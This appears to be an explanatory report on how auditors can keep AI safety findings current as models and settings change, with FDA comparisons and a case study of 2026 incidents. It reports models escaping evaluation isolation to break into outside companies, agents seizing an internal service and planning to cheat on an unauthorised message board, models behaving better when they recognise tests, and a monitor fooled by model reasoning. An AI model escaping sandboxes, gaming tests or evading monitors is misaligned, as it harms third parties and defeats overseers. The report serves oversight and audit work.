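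Engineers can change a product's behaviour without changing the model's weights by loosening a filter, rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), or connecting the model to a new tool. Each edit may be easy to read, but its effect depends on how the model responds. Over time, such edits can add up to configuration drift, in which the product's settings no longer match the ones the auditor examined.

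A company could invalidate a finding about what its product can do by raising a usage limit, without changing the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes testing models on hacking tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

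Some audit findings go out of date because attackers improve. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An incident-response team that was fast enough for the first kind of attack might be too slow for the second, even if its procedures had not changed.

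### What ten runs can show

AISI has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which an AI agent must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in its development), which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

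If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Ten runs leave a wide range of plausible success rates, from 7% to 65% for the early version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. These tests measured what the model could do to a network with no active defenders, so they did not directly test a control, but an auditor who retests a control after an update has the same statistical problem.

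The table shows roughly how many runs of each version an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level.

| True change between versions | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| Attack succeeds in 60% of runs instead of 30% | 40 |
| Attack succeeds in 45% of runs instead of 30% | 160 |
| Filter misses 2% of dangerous requests instead of 1% | 2,300 |

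AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so 40 runs of both versions could use 8 billion. The last row is the most worrying for an auditor of safeguards, because even a doubling in the share of dangerous requests that a filter misses takes thousands of attempts to detect. Software can make that many attempts at little expense, but a team of expert attackers can't.

Running different tests is often more informative than repeating one. The newer checkpoint completed AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the early version had never done. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests and found that the version released in April was much stronger than the early one. A graded result, such as the number of steps completed, also gives more information than a pass or fail.

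The two versions shared a name, which caused confusion. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about the early version but not the one Anthropic released. An audit report should therefore identify the exact checkpoint. AISI similarly concluded from its own results that a model's capabilities can jump without a new release.

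When samples are small, it is safer to let a finding lapse unless new tests show that the control still meets its limit. If an auditor instead reopened a finding only after a statistically significant deterioration, a change as large as the one from 3 to 6 successes would not reopen it. If a filter may miss at most 1% of a certain kind of attack, about 300 attacks in a row without a miss would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The developer could run these tests automatically after each update and let the auditor repeat a sample.

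### When the model recognises the test

Repeating a test is less useful if the model increasingly recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Such a rise can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, an auditor would measure misbehaviour in 9.8% of all tests. If it recognises 20.6%, the figure would fall to 7.9%, and at 90% to 1%. The auditor might credit the developer's safety training with the improvement, although the model treated real users no better than before. This example is simplified, because an actual model may recognise a test and misbehave anyway, or give no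 sign that it has recognised one.

An auditor can record the recognition rate next to each result and treat a sharp rise as a reason to doubt comparisons with earlier versions. Measuring the rate usually requires access to the model's written reasoning. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI gave Apollo Research time-limited access to the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a study of scheming. Where privacy rules allow, the auditor can also compare the test results with a sample of real conversations.

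Repeated tests can also leak into training, so that the model has in effect seen the answers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding distinctive "canary" data to the tests, which can later be used to check whether a model was trained on them. Even so, an auditor needs some new tests each time and enough unchanged ones to compare versions.

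### Checking that customers get the audited system

All of this assumes the auditor knows which system customers are using and how it is configured. The auditor can check the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change the code. But a matching hash shows only that the company still has the audited file, and its servers may be running another one. A different hash doesn't show whether the change matters. The auditor also needs a record of the rest of the system, such as the system prompt, the filter's version and threshold, the tools and the routing rules.

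Auditors can also send the same prompts to the audited version and the public product. If the product would answer 2% of prompts differently, 200 prompts have a 98% chance of revealing at least one difference. If it would answer only one in 1,000 differently, the chance is 18%. These figures assume that an unchanged model always gives the same answer. Most chatbots vary their wording at random, so auditors have to send each prompt many times and compare how often each kind of answer comes up.

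A dishonest developer could give the auditor's account the approved version of a model and give everyone else a different one. The auditor should therefore send some prompts through ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify, from different places and at different times of day. This method can't reach models that only employees use, or copies in a customer's own data centre. Auditors need access to the company's servers and logs to check those, and may eventually need hardware that can prove which model it is running.

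### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A manufacturer normally has to return to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from new data could therefore need repeated reviews. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the resulting law, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a change consistent with the approved plan needs no new application.

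FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts, and the current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps them:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how the device should perform after each one.
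2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, with pass marks set beforehand.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with the risks.

A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on X-rays from more hospitals if the new version detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags at most 15% of healthy ones. The FDA wants the test images to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different sites, so the manufacturer sets aside images from hospitals it did not use for training.

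| Proposed update | Test result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on 20,000 more X-rays | Detects 94%, wrongly flags 12% | The manufacturer releases it and records the change |
| Another round of retraining | Detects 95%, wrongly flags 18% | It fails the plan's test, so releasing it would probably require a new FDA review |
| Extension to children | The plan covers only adults | The ordinary rules apply and would probably require a new review |
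| Corrected spelling in a menu | No significant effect on safety | The manufacturer records the change and needs no plan for it |

Although the FDA's guidance isn't binding, an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize devices or go to court to stop sales. The FDA also considers the manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for designing, testing and documenting products), because that system will govern later changes. For devices that need the strictest approval, the FDA must reject the plan if the quality system doesn't meet the requirements.

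Congress added a safeguard against gradual decline. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For that comparison, they may use only the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, without any changes made later under that device's change plan. Otherwise, small losses could accumulate from one device to the next. An AI developer's updates could cause the same problem. If each update may make a filter one percentage point worse than the last version, twelve updates could cut its success rate from 94% to 82%. An auditor should therefore compare every new version with the one that passed the audit.

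The FDA also recommends telling users that a device has such a plan, what has changed, and how well the device now performs. Users of an audited chatbot rarely get comparable information. A public version history would help them see whether an audit still applies.

### Weak points of advance approval

The manufacturer runs the tests itself, and the FDA does not approve each result before release, so an unlucky or dishonest manufacturer could keep retraining until a version passed. Suppose the program detects only 88% of collapsed lungs and the test set contains 200 of them. A single version has about a 23% chance of reaching the 90% pass mark by luck. With five independent tries, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images for each one.

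A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw and made. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the program may become less accurate even though nobody has updated it. The law allows the FDA to require notification when a device doesn't function as intended, but this helps only if somebody notices the problem.

The larger difficulty for AI companies is that pass marks suit products with a narrow job. A program that looks for collapsed lungs can be right or wrong in a few well-defined ways, but people use a general chatbot for so many purposes that no short list of pass marks could cover them all. Pass marks are better suited to single controls, such as a filter against help with biological weapons. The filter has one job, so a developer and an auditor could agree in advance which changes to it are acceptable and what tests it must pass. They would still have to do without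 the FDA's power to take an unsafe product off the market.

### Conditions, triggers and expiry dates

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach validity conditions to each finding, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the product. When a condition no longer holds, the finding is flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it. For example, an auditor might report that a filter blocked 99% of a set of attacks on a named checkpoint, at a stated threshold, in a public chatbot without web access. A customer who uses the same model with web access would know that the finding doesn't cover that use.

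Certifiers in information security and aviation already use versions of this idea. An aviation company must apply to amend its certificate if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the certificate's requirements. But AI products may change far more often, and their behaviour can shift gradually. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require a new audit, and warn auditors against overreacting.

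The auditor and developer can at least settle the question for one control. A list of re-audit triggers for the filter might look like this:

| Event | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|
| The developer makes the filter stricter | It stands, and the developer records the change |
| The developer rewrites the system prompt | It stands if the filter passes the agreed automatic tests |
| The developer loosens the filter or gives the model web access | The auditor suspends it and retests the filter |
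| The developer replaces the filter or the model | It lapses |
| Someone finds an attack that defeats similar filters elsewhere | The auditor reviews it at once, although the product is unchanged |

A finding should also expire, because the developer may fail to report a trigger, or many minor changes may add up to a major one. The auditor could set the finding to expire after six months or twenty minor changes, whichever comes first.

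These rules give developers a reason to describe changes as minor. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies also benefit from close monitoring because it helps them avoid accidentally making their products worse. That is probably true of faults that annoy customers, but customers don't complain when a filter stops blocking dangerous answers. The auditor should therefore read the change log and retest a few of the changes that the developer called minor.

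### How often to check, and what software can check all the time

Brundage and colleagues want things that change faster to be checked more often. They suggest examining governance, safety culture, incident response and security in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review, and software would continuously monitor product settings, user behaviour and the answers customers receive.

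Major AI releases come much more often than ordinary internal audits. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two to three years. For urgent problems, they can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, but it provides only limited assurance. With a major release every 110 days, an eight-week review could still take half the time between releases. Auditors who want to publish useful findings about a model need to prepare most of their tests before its release.

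The right frequency for tests can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. Over a year, the tasks AI could complete would become almost three times as long at the November rate and almost six times as long at the February rate. An auditor who had scheduled yearly tests of a company's defences based on the first estimate should have brought the next test forward.

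Continuous auditing, in which software tests controls automatically, is older than modern AI. AT&T's Bell Laboratories built an early system in 1989 to check the company's billing. To test a misuse filter, a program could send 50 known dangerous requests through every product each day. If the filter were off in one product, none of the requests sent through it would be flagged, and the auditor would know that day. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its filters were missing some contractors' conversations. Daily test requests would have revealed that gap only if they had followed the same route as the contractors' traffic.

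Gradual decline takes longer to detect. If the share of requests that the filter blocks falls from 99% to 97%, the program needs to send about 770 requests to have a good chance of detecting the drop, which takes just over two weeks at 50 a day. The program won't find new methods of attack, because it sends only known ones.

False alarms can also make such a system useless. If a program runs 500 checks a day and 1% of them raise a false alarm, staff receive five false alarms a day and may stop reading them. Starting with a few tests of key controls is better. Gomez and colleagues add that these systems are expensive to build and maintain, handle sensitive data and need auditing themselves.

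### How much old results count after a change

When a finding lapses, the evidence behind it still has some value. In the earlier example, ten clean checks of a filter changed the auditor's belief from Beta(1, 4) to Beta(1, 14), lowering the mean estimate of the defect rate from 0.20 to 0.07.

Suppose the developer then makes a major change to the filter. If the auditor thinks the old results are about half as informative as new ones, ten clean checks count as five. The belief becomes Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.10, which is the same chance of being defective as the second control in the example. If the change made the old results uninformative, the mean would return to 0.20 and the filter would again be the better one to check. With the old results at half weight, five clean checks of the changed filter would bring the mean back to 0.07.

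Half weight is a judgement, and the auditor should vary it with the size of the change. If three of the ten earlier checks had found defects, giving all ten results half weight would lower the estimated defect rate from 0.27 to 0.25. A developer could then improve its record slightly by making any large change, whether or not it fixed the problem. The auditor can prevent this by counting old defects in full until the developer has shown that it repaired them.

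| Earlier results | Estimate before the change | All results at half weight | Clean results at half weight, defects in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clean checks | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Seven clean, three defective | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

### Auditing the model or the process that changes it

An auditor who can't keep up with every new version could examine how the company approves changes, including who may change a filter, which tests a new version must pass and who can stop a release. This process usually changes more slowly than the products, so a finding about it stays valid longer. It also covers versions that don't exist yet, and internal research models that, as Gomez and colleagues point out, may change too quickly to audit one by one. The FDA relies on a manufacturer's quality system for much the same reason.

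Auditing the approval process and a sample of changes can take far less time than checking every change. If a developer changes its filters 60 times a year and each change takes three days to check, checking them all takes 180 days. The auditor could instead spend 30 days on the approval process and another 30 tracing ten randomly chosen changes from the first request to the live product. If 12 of the 60 changes had skipped a required test, the sample would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If only three had, the chance would be 43%.

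The case for testing the model is that staff can follow a good process and still release something dangerous. Training that improves a chatbot's homework help might weaken its refusals in a language that the company's tests don't include. The model would still pass every test, managers would approve it, and the records would show no problem. A process audit would also miss changes made outside the process, unless the auditor compared the approved settings with those in the live products.

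For most controls, the process is the better place to start, as long as the auditor traces some changes through to the product. If the change records are incomplete, the auditor should treat earlier findings as lapsed until new tests confirm them. Controls against the worst harms need direct tests after every major change, even when the process is sound, because one unexpected shift in the model's behaviour could cause a catastrophe.

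## The 2026 test-environment incidents: who had checked the isolation?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Isolation, the barrier between a model under test and the internet, should have prevented this. In the invented assurance map, only the engineers who built the isolation had checked it. The public accounts of the real incidents give little sign that any outsider had checked it.

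Isolation matters more in these tests than in ordinary use because developers switch other safeguards off. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters and automatic review of risky actions that its customers' versions have. Isolation is a key control in such tests because little else can stop an attack in time if it fails. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on this one layer of defence.

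| Disclosed | What happened | Control that failed, as the developer described it | Who ran the environment | Earlier outside check of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | Controls isolating the tests from the internet | OpenAI | None known |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, the first in April | A configuration that should have kept internet access closed | Irregular, an outside testing firm | None known |
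| 5 August | Meta's model broke into another company | A "misconfiguration by Irregular" that opened internet access | Irregular | None known |
| September | Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January | The same kind of misconfiguration | Irregular | None known |
| September | Google's model broke into three companies in May | Unclear from press coverage | Irregular | None known |

OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as very brief and vague. Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026). The account of the Google case here comes from the blog of the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

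"None known" leaves open the possibility that someone checked, since companies often keep security tests confidential and Irregular may have commissioned some too. Outsiders had checked other controls. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government teams tested its safeguards. But testing a model's safeguards doesn't show whether a testing firm's machine is connected to the internet.

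### Two kinds of failure

The tests at Irregular were supposed to run without internet access, and the models' instructions said there was none, but the connection was open when they ran. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that neither had known about the open connection.

An auditor could have discovered this in minutes by trying to load a web page from the test machine. Reading records of the tests would have worked much less well. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six led to the three incidents it disclosed in July, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six.

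OpenAI's isolation was weak in its design. Its engineers had restricted the network as they intended, but the restrictions depended on supporting software with flaws that nobody knew about. An auditor who checked only the settings would probably have found nothing wrong. To find the weakness directly, an auditor would have had to attack the environment, using skilled people or a capable model. That might take as long as the 30 working days that METR and Redwood later spent on OpenAI's monitoring.

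There was an easier way to learn that something was wrong, because OpenAI's own staff had already seen the signs:

| Date | Warning and response |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents using internet access they were not allowed to have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation need not stop |
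| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and began repairs |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was, a mistake similar to the one the inspectors at Davis-Besse had made.

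An auditor reading the alert records in early July could have asked, without any hacking skill, who had tested the repairs before the evaluations restarted. A re-audit trigger could have required this test. Once agents had defeated part of the isolation, every earlier finding about it should have lapsed, and someone outside the repair team should have attacked the rebuilt version before the evaluations resumed. The drawback is that this would have delayed the evaluations, which OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards a model needs.

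### Why a testing firm needs its own row on the map

Irregular supplies developers with environments for testing their models. An assurance map would normally list it in the column for who checks a control, as the outside evaluator that measures a model's dangerous abilities. The incidents showed that it was also operating a key control itself.

At least four developers depended on that control. Besides the cases in the table, OpenAI disclosed another incident in Irregular's environment, as Willison noted in August. OpenAI and Anthropic each described a test in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so both companies' models may have gone wrong in the same exercise. An Irregular spokesperson told The Record that the three incidents known by early August came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

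If each developer drew up its map alone, isolation would appear as four separate entries, which would falsely suggest that the four controls were independent. If four developers use independent environments that each have a 10% chance of being left open, the chance that all four are open is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 if they share one such environment. Auditing a shared environment is also worth more under the priority rule, because *L* includes possible losses at every customer. One audit of the firm that runs it could do as much good as four audits of similar environments that developers run themselves.

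No single developer has much reason to pay for that audit, since its competitors would get most of the benefit. Each may also assume that the firm or another customer has already checked. In this case, the earliest known incident was in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. The customers could instead share the cost of one auditor and all receive the report. The factory audits in Gujarat suggest that the customers should choose the auditor, rather than the firm.

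In its public response, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributed the unlucky company name to human oversight and said its own deep audit was still under way. It also acknowledged that it had unintentionally made internet access available, according to CyberScoop. But The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that the response added nothing to earlier disclosures and omitted the total number of incidents.

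The spokesperson had also told The Record that there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether this referred to faulty settings or to undisclosed incidents. The settings may well have been fixed by then, but two more disclosures about Irregular's tests followed in September. An auditor should have asked the firm for a list of every test that ran with the faulty settings and whose model each one involved, because each customer could search only its own records.

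Other evaluators, including government ones, also need a row. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no isolation failed. In such a test, the key controls are clear limits on what the model may do online and a monitor that can stop it.

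### Where the developers moved their effort

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. It soon restarted the internal ones, but kept external evaluations of unreleased models paused until it had written new rules for the organisations that run them. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

Under the new rules, testers must by default run cyber evaluations without internet access and confirm before each one that the connection is closed. They should let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, tell it plainly which systems are off limits, and monitor it in real time. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. It does not say who will check that they keep the commitment, and without such checks, the commitment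 would do little to change which controls have been verified.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of a security drive that began in April rather than in response to the incidents. Most teams had met its goals by early summer. The drive improved many of the company's own defences, including the isolated environments in which it runs its models, but Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by third parties. So Anthropic's largest transfer of staff took place while the faulty environment was in use but did not cover it.

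OpenAI rebuilt the isolation. Risky tests now run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, so one failure should not be enough to let a model out. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack the environment regularly. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, whereas on 27 June the burden was to show that an alert was real.

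Both companies now rely more on software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though it already knew the outcome when it ran this test. When Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on its three July incidents, they missed the one that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. METR and Redwood also found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in the autumn. An auditor shouldn't give isolation lower priority merely because a company now has a monitor as well.

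The incidents also showed the need to check that a test has a solution, a control that few people would have thought to list. In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board where they planned ways to cheat. Removing impossible tasks would not have repaired the isolation, but it would have given agents less reason to get around it. Anthropic's rules now ask testers to confirm that a solution exists.

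### What METR and Redwood could investigate

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to examine the Hugging Face incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

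Within that scope they had good access. They read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

OpenAI first gave the outside reviewers about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers noted in a draft that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records selected by a simpler and broader rule. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six. Auditors who receive a sample from a developer should always ask how the developer selected it.

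OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could tell readers whether the removals mattered. They reported no important removals beyond those marked in the text. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also admitted that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, though they stand by their conclusions.

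The investigation therefore explains the agents' behaviour much better than the failed control. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and advise on improvements, and its internal safety bodies reviewed the repairs. These checks may have been thorough, but an outside auditor would need to see the results before relying on the checks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether a developer's fixes address the causes, which could take weeks or months.

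Anthropic has agreed to a longer investigation by METR, lasting eight weeks unless the two extend it. METR has access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. In August, before METR had started, Anthropic's staff were collecting records for the investigation when they noticed some that their first search had missed. These records contained the fourth incident.

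### How far to change a plan after an incident

An incident at one developer is a good reason for others to check the same control at once. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed anything since April, but Anthropic began a review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had found three incidents by the following day. In the priority rule, OpenAI's incident raised *p*, the chance of a defect, for every developer that ran similar tests.

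But quick searches can miss incidents, and first explanations can be wrong. After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have taken their stated beliefs at face value. An auditor who had accepted the July account would have checked only network settings. Testing how models behave when the barriers fail now looks equally necessary.

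Another audit of isolation adds less once developers, security firms and evaluators are all examining it, and other controls can fail for unrelated reasons. For example, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters became public in August, while attention was on escaped agents. An auditor could therefore use the reserve days to check isolation immediately, then recalculate the whole plan when the first results arrive, instead of moving all its staff to the control getting the most news coverage.

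### Would a plan from early 2026 have ranked isolation high?

The control that failed seems an obvious one to have checked after an incident, so a fair test is whether an auditor could have seen its importance from what was public a few months earlier. The auditor's estimates would not have needed to be exact, because in the invented example, the best plan still included isolation when the estimates had large errors.

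Auditors had good reasons to rank isolation high. Testing models without their safeguards was already normal, and Brundage and colleagues had recommended it in January. An auditor who worked backwards from a cyberattack could have found that only the isolation would stop a model during such a test. Brundage and colleagues had also warned about poorly protected internal systems. And in November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed a hacking campaign carried out mostly by AI, so a model that escaped could plausibly do serious damage.

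However, specialists who wrote plans at the time did not draw this conclusion. The sample risk register that Gomez and colleagues published in 2025 does not include a model breaking out of a test. Their plan covers the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, but not whether the tests themselves are dangerous. The register was only an illustration, so the omission is only suggestive evidence.

People with far more information also underrated the risk. Anthropic's security drive in April overlooked outside evaluations, and OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue in June despite direct evidence of trouble. One of the outside investigators titled her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Some of her surprise may have been about how hundreds of agents worked together, but an auditor didn't need to predict that to worry about isolation.

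A careful auditor in early 2026 would probably have put the isolation of a developer's own test environment on the list of controls to check, though perhaps not near the top. They would probably have left out Irregular's environment, because plans treated evaluators as providers of assurance. This judgement rests on a handful of documents. Real audit plans from that time would be much better evidence, but few AI developers had any.

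It would also be unfair to condemn a plan just because a control it left out failed. If an auditor omits ten controls and each has a 5% chance of failing seriously within a year, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will. Auditors can make later judgements fairer by dating each plan and recording the estimates behind it and the reason for each omission. After a failure, others could then see whether the auditor had overlooked available evidence or made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

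## What the new audit rules and pledges require

An auditor who has ranked a developer's controls still has to work within the law, agreement or contract that governs the audit. By the end of 2026, such documents ranged from a one-page accord signed at the White House to a detailed European code. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which is known as embedding.

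| | White House accord | EU Code of Practice | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The six companies that signed | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| What outsiders check | Whether controls "are operating as intended" | How dangerous a model is, for each serious risk | At Anthropic, safety practices, incidents and alignment; at OpenAI, four separate assignments |
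| How often | No interval given | Around a model's release, with exceptions | Continuously at Anthropic; for four months or six weeks in two of OpenAI's assignments |
| What reopens a finding | Nothing specified | Evidence against the developer's case that the risk is acceptable | No fixed triggers, but evaluators can follow changes while they are there |
| Who sets the scope | Left open; the company hires the auditor | The developer, within the code's requirements | The developer limits access, and evaluators choose their methods within those limits |
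| Reliance on internal checks | No limit given | Outside tests add to the developer's own and can sometimes be skipped | Left to the evaluators |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company pledges to monitor its models with internal controls and have an internal team confirm that the controls work. It will also bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee will receive all the reports. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems as examples, but does not name theft of a model's weights.

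The outside auditor has to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Read literally, that covers whether the controls work as designed (operating effectiveness) but not whether the design is adequate (design effectiveness). In July, OpenAI's network restrictions were set as its engineers intended, and the agents still got out. A company that wanted an easy audit could hold its auditor to that wording, so the auditor should make sure the contract also covers design.

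The accord would not prevent this. According to National Law Review, it carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence, how to test, and whether anyone publishes the results. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

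On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates, which CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

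The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. An auditor who is there in January can point out gaps in the draft standards while they are still easy to fix, but one who helps write the standards will later be checking their own work.

The board committee's first meeting will probably come too early for a proper outside report. Even an audit at the lightest of the four AI Assurance Levels takes weeks to a few months, so the directors will mostly have to rely on the internal team's account. They could still ask at the meeting which controls the auditor will leave out and why, as the boards of companies with internal auditors are supposed to do.

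CNA's report does not name an auditor for any of the six companies. Anthropic and OpenAI may propose evaluators they already work with, but those evaluators might not cover everything on the accord's list. For example, OpenAI's four assignments do not appear to include its controls against biological weapons.

Academics disagree about whether a voluntary accord is enough. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told KIOS that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

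The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. The next official document may come from a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced it on 4 October, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due at the beginning of February, one day after the second set of deadlines, when the task force will have hardly any audit results to learn from.

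### Europe's code and the American states

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta, which signed the White House accord, declined to sign the code when it came out. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models capable enough to pose what the act calls systemic risks. Signatories must test these models themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders test them.

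A developer can do without the outsiders in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe as one already accepted as a safe point of comparison. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

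The first exception depends on a comparison the developer makes, so an outsider with limited time might do more good by checking that comparison than by repeating the tests on another model. The second exception could apply quite often because so few qualified evaluators are available.

The code's requirement for outsiders is also about evaluations, not audits, so a developer could meet it without any outsider looking at how the developer protects its weights or decides on releases. Where outside tests run matters more as rules require more of them, since most of the known break-ins of 2026 began in a testing firm's environment.

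The code comes closest to having re-audit triggers. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, again with exceptions. But updating the report does not automatically bring back the outside testers.

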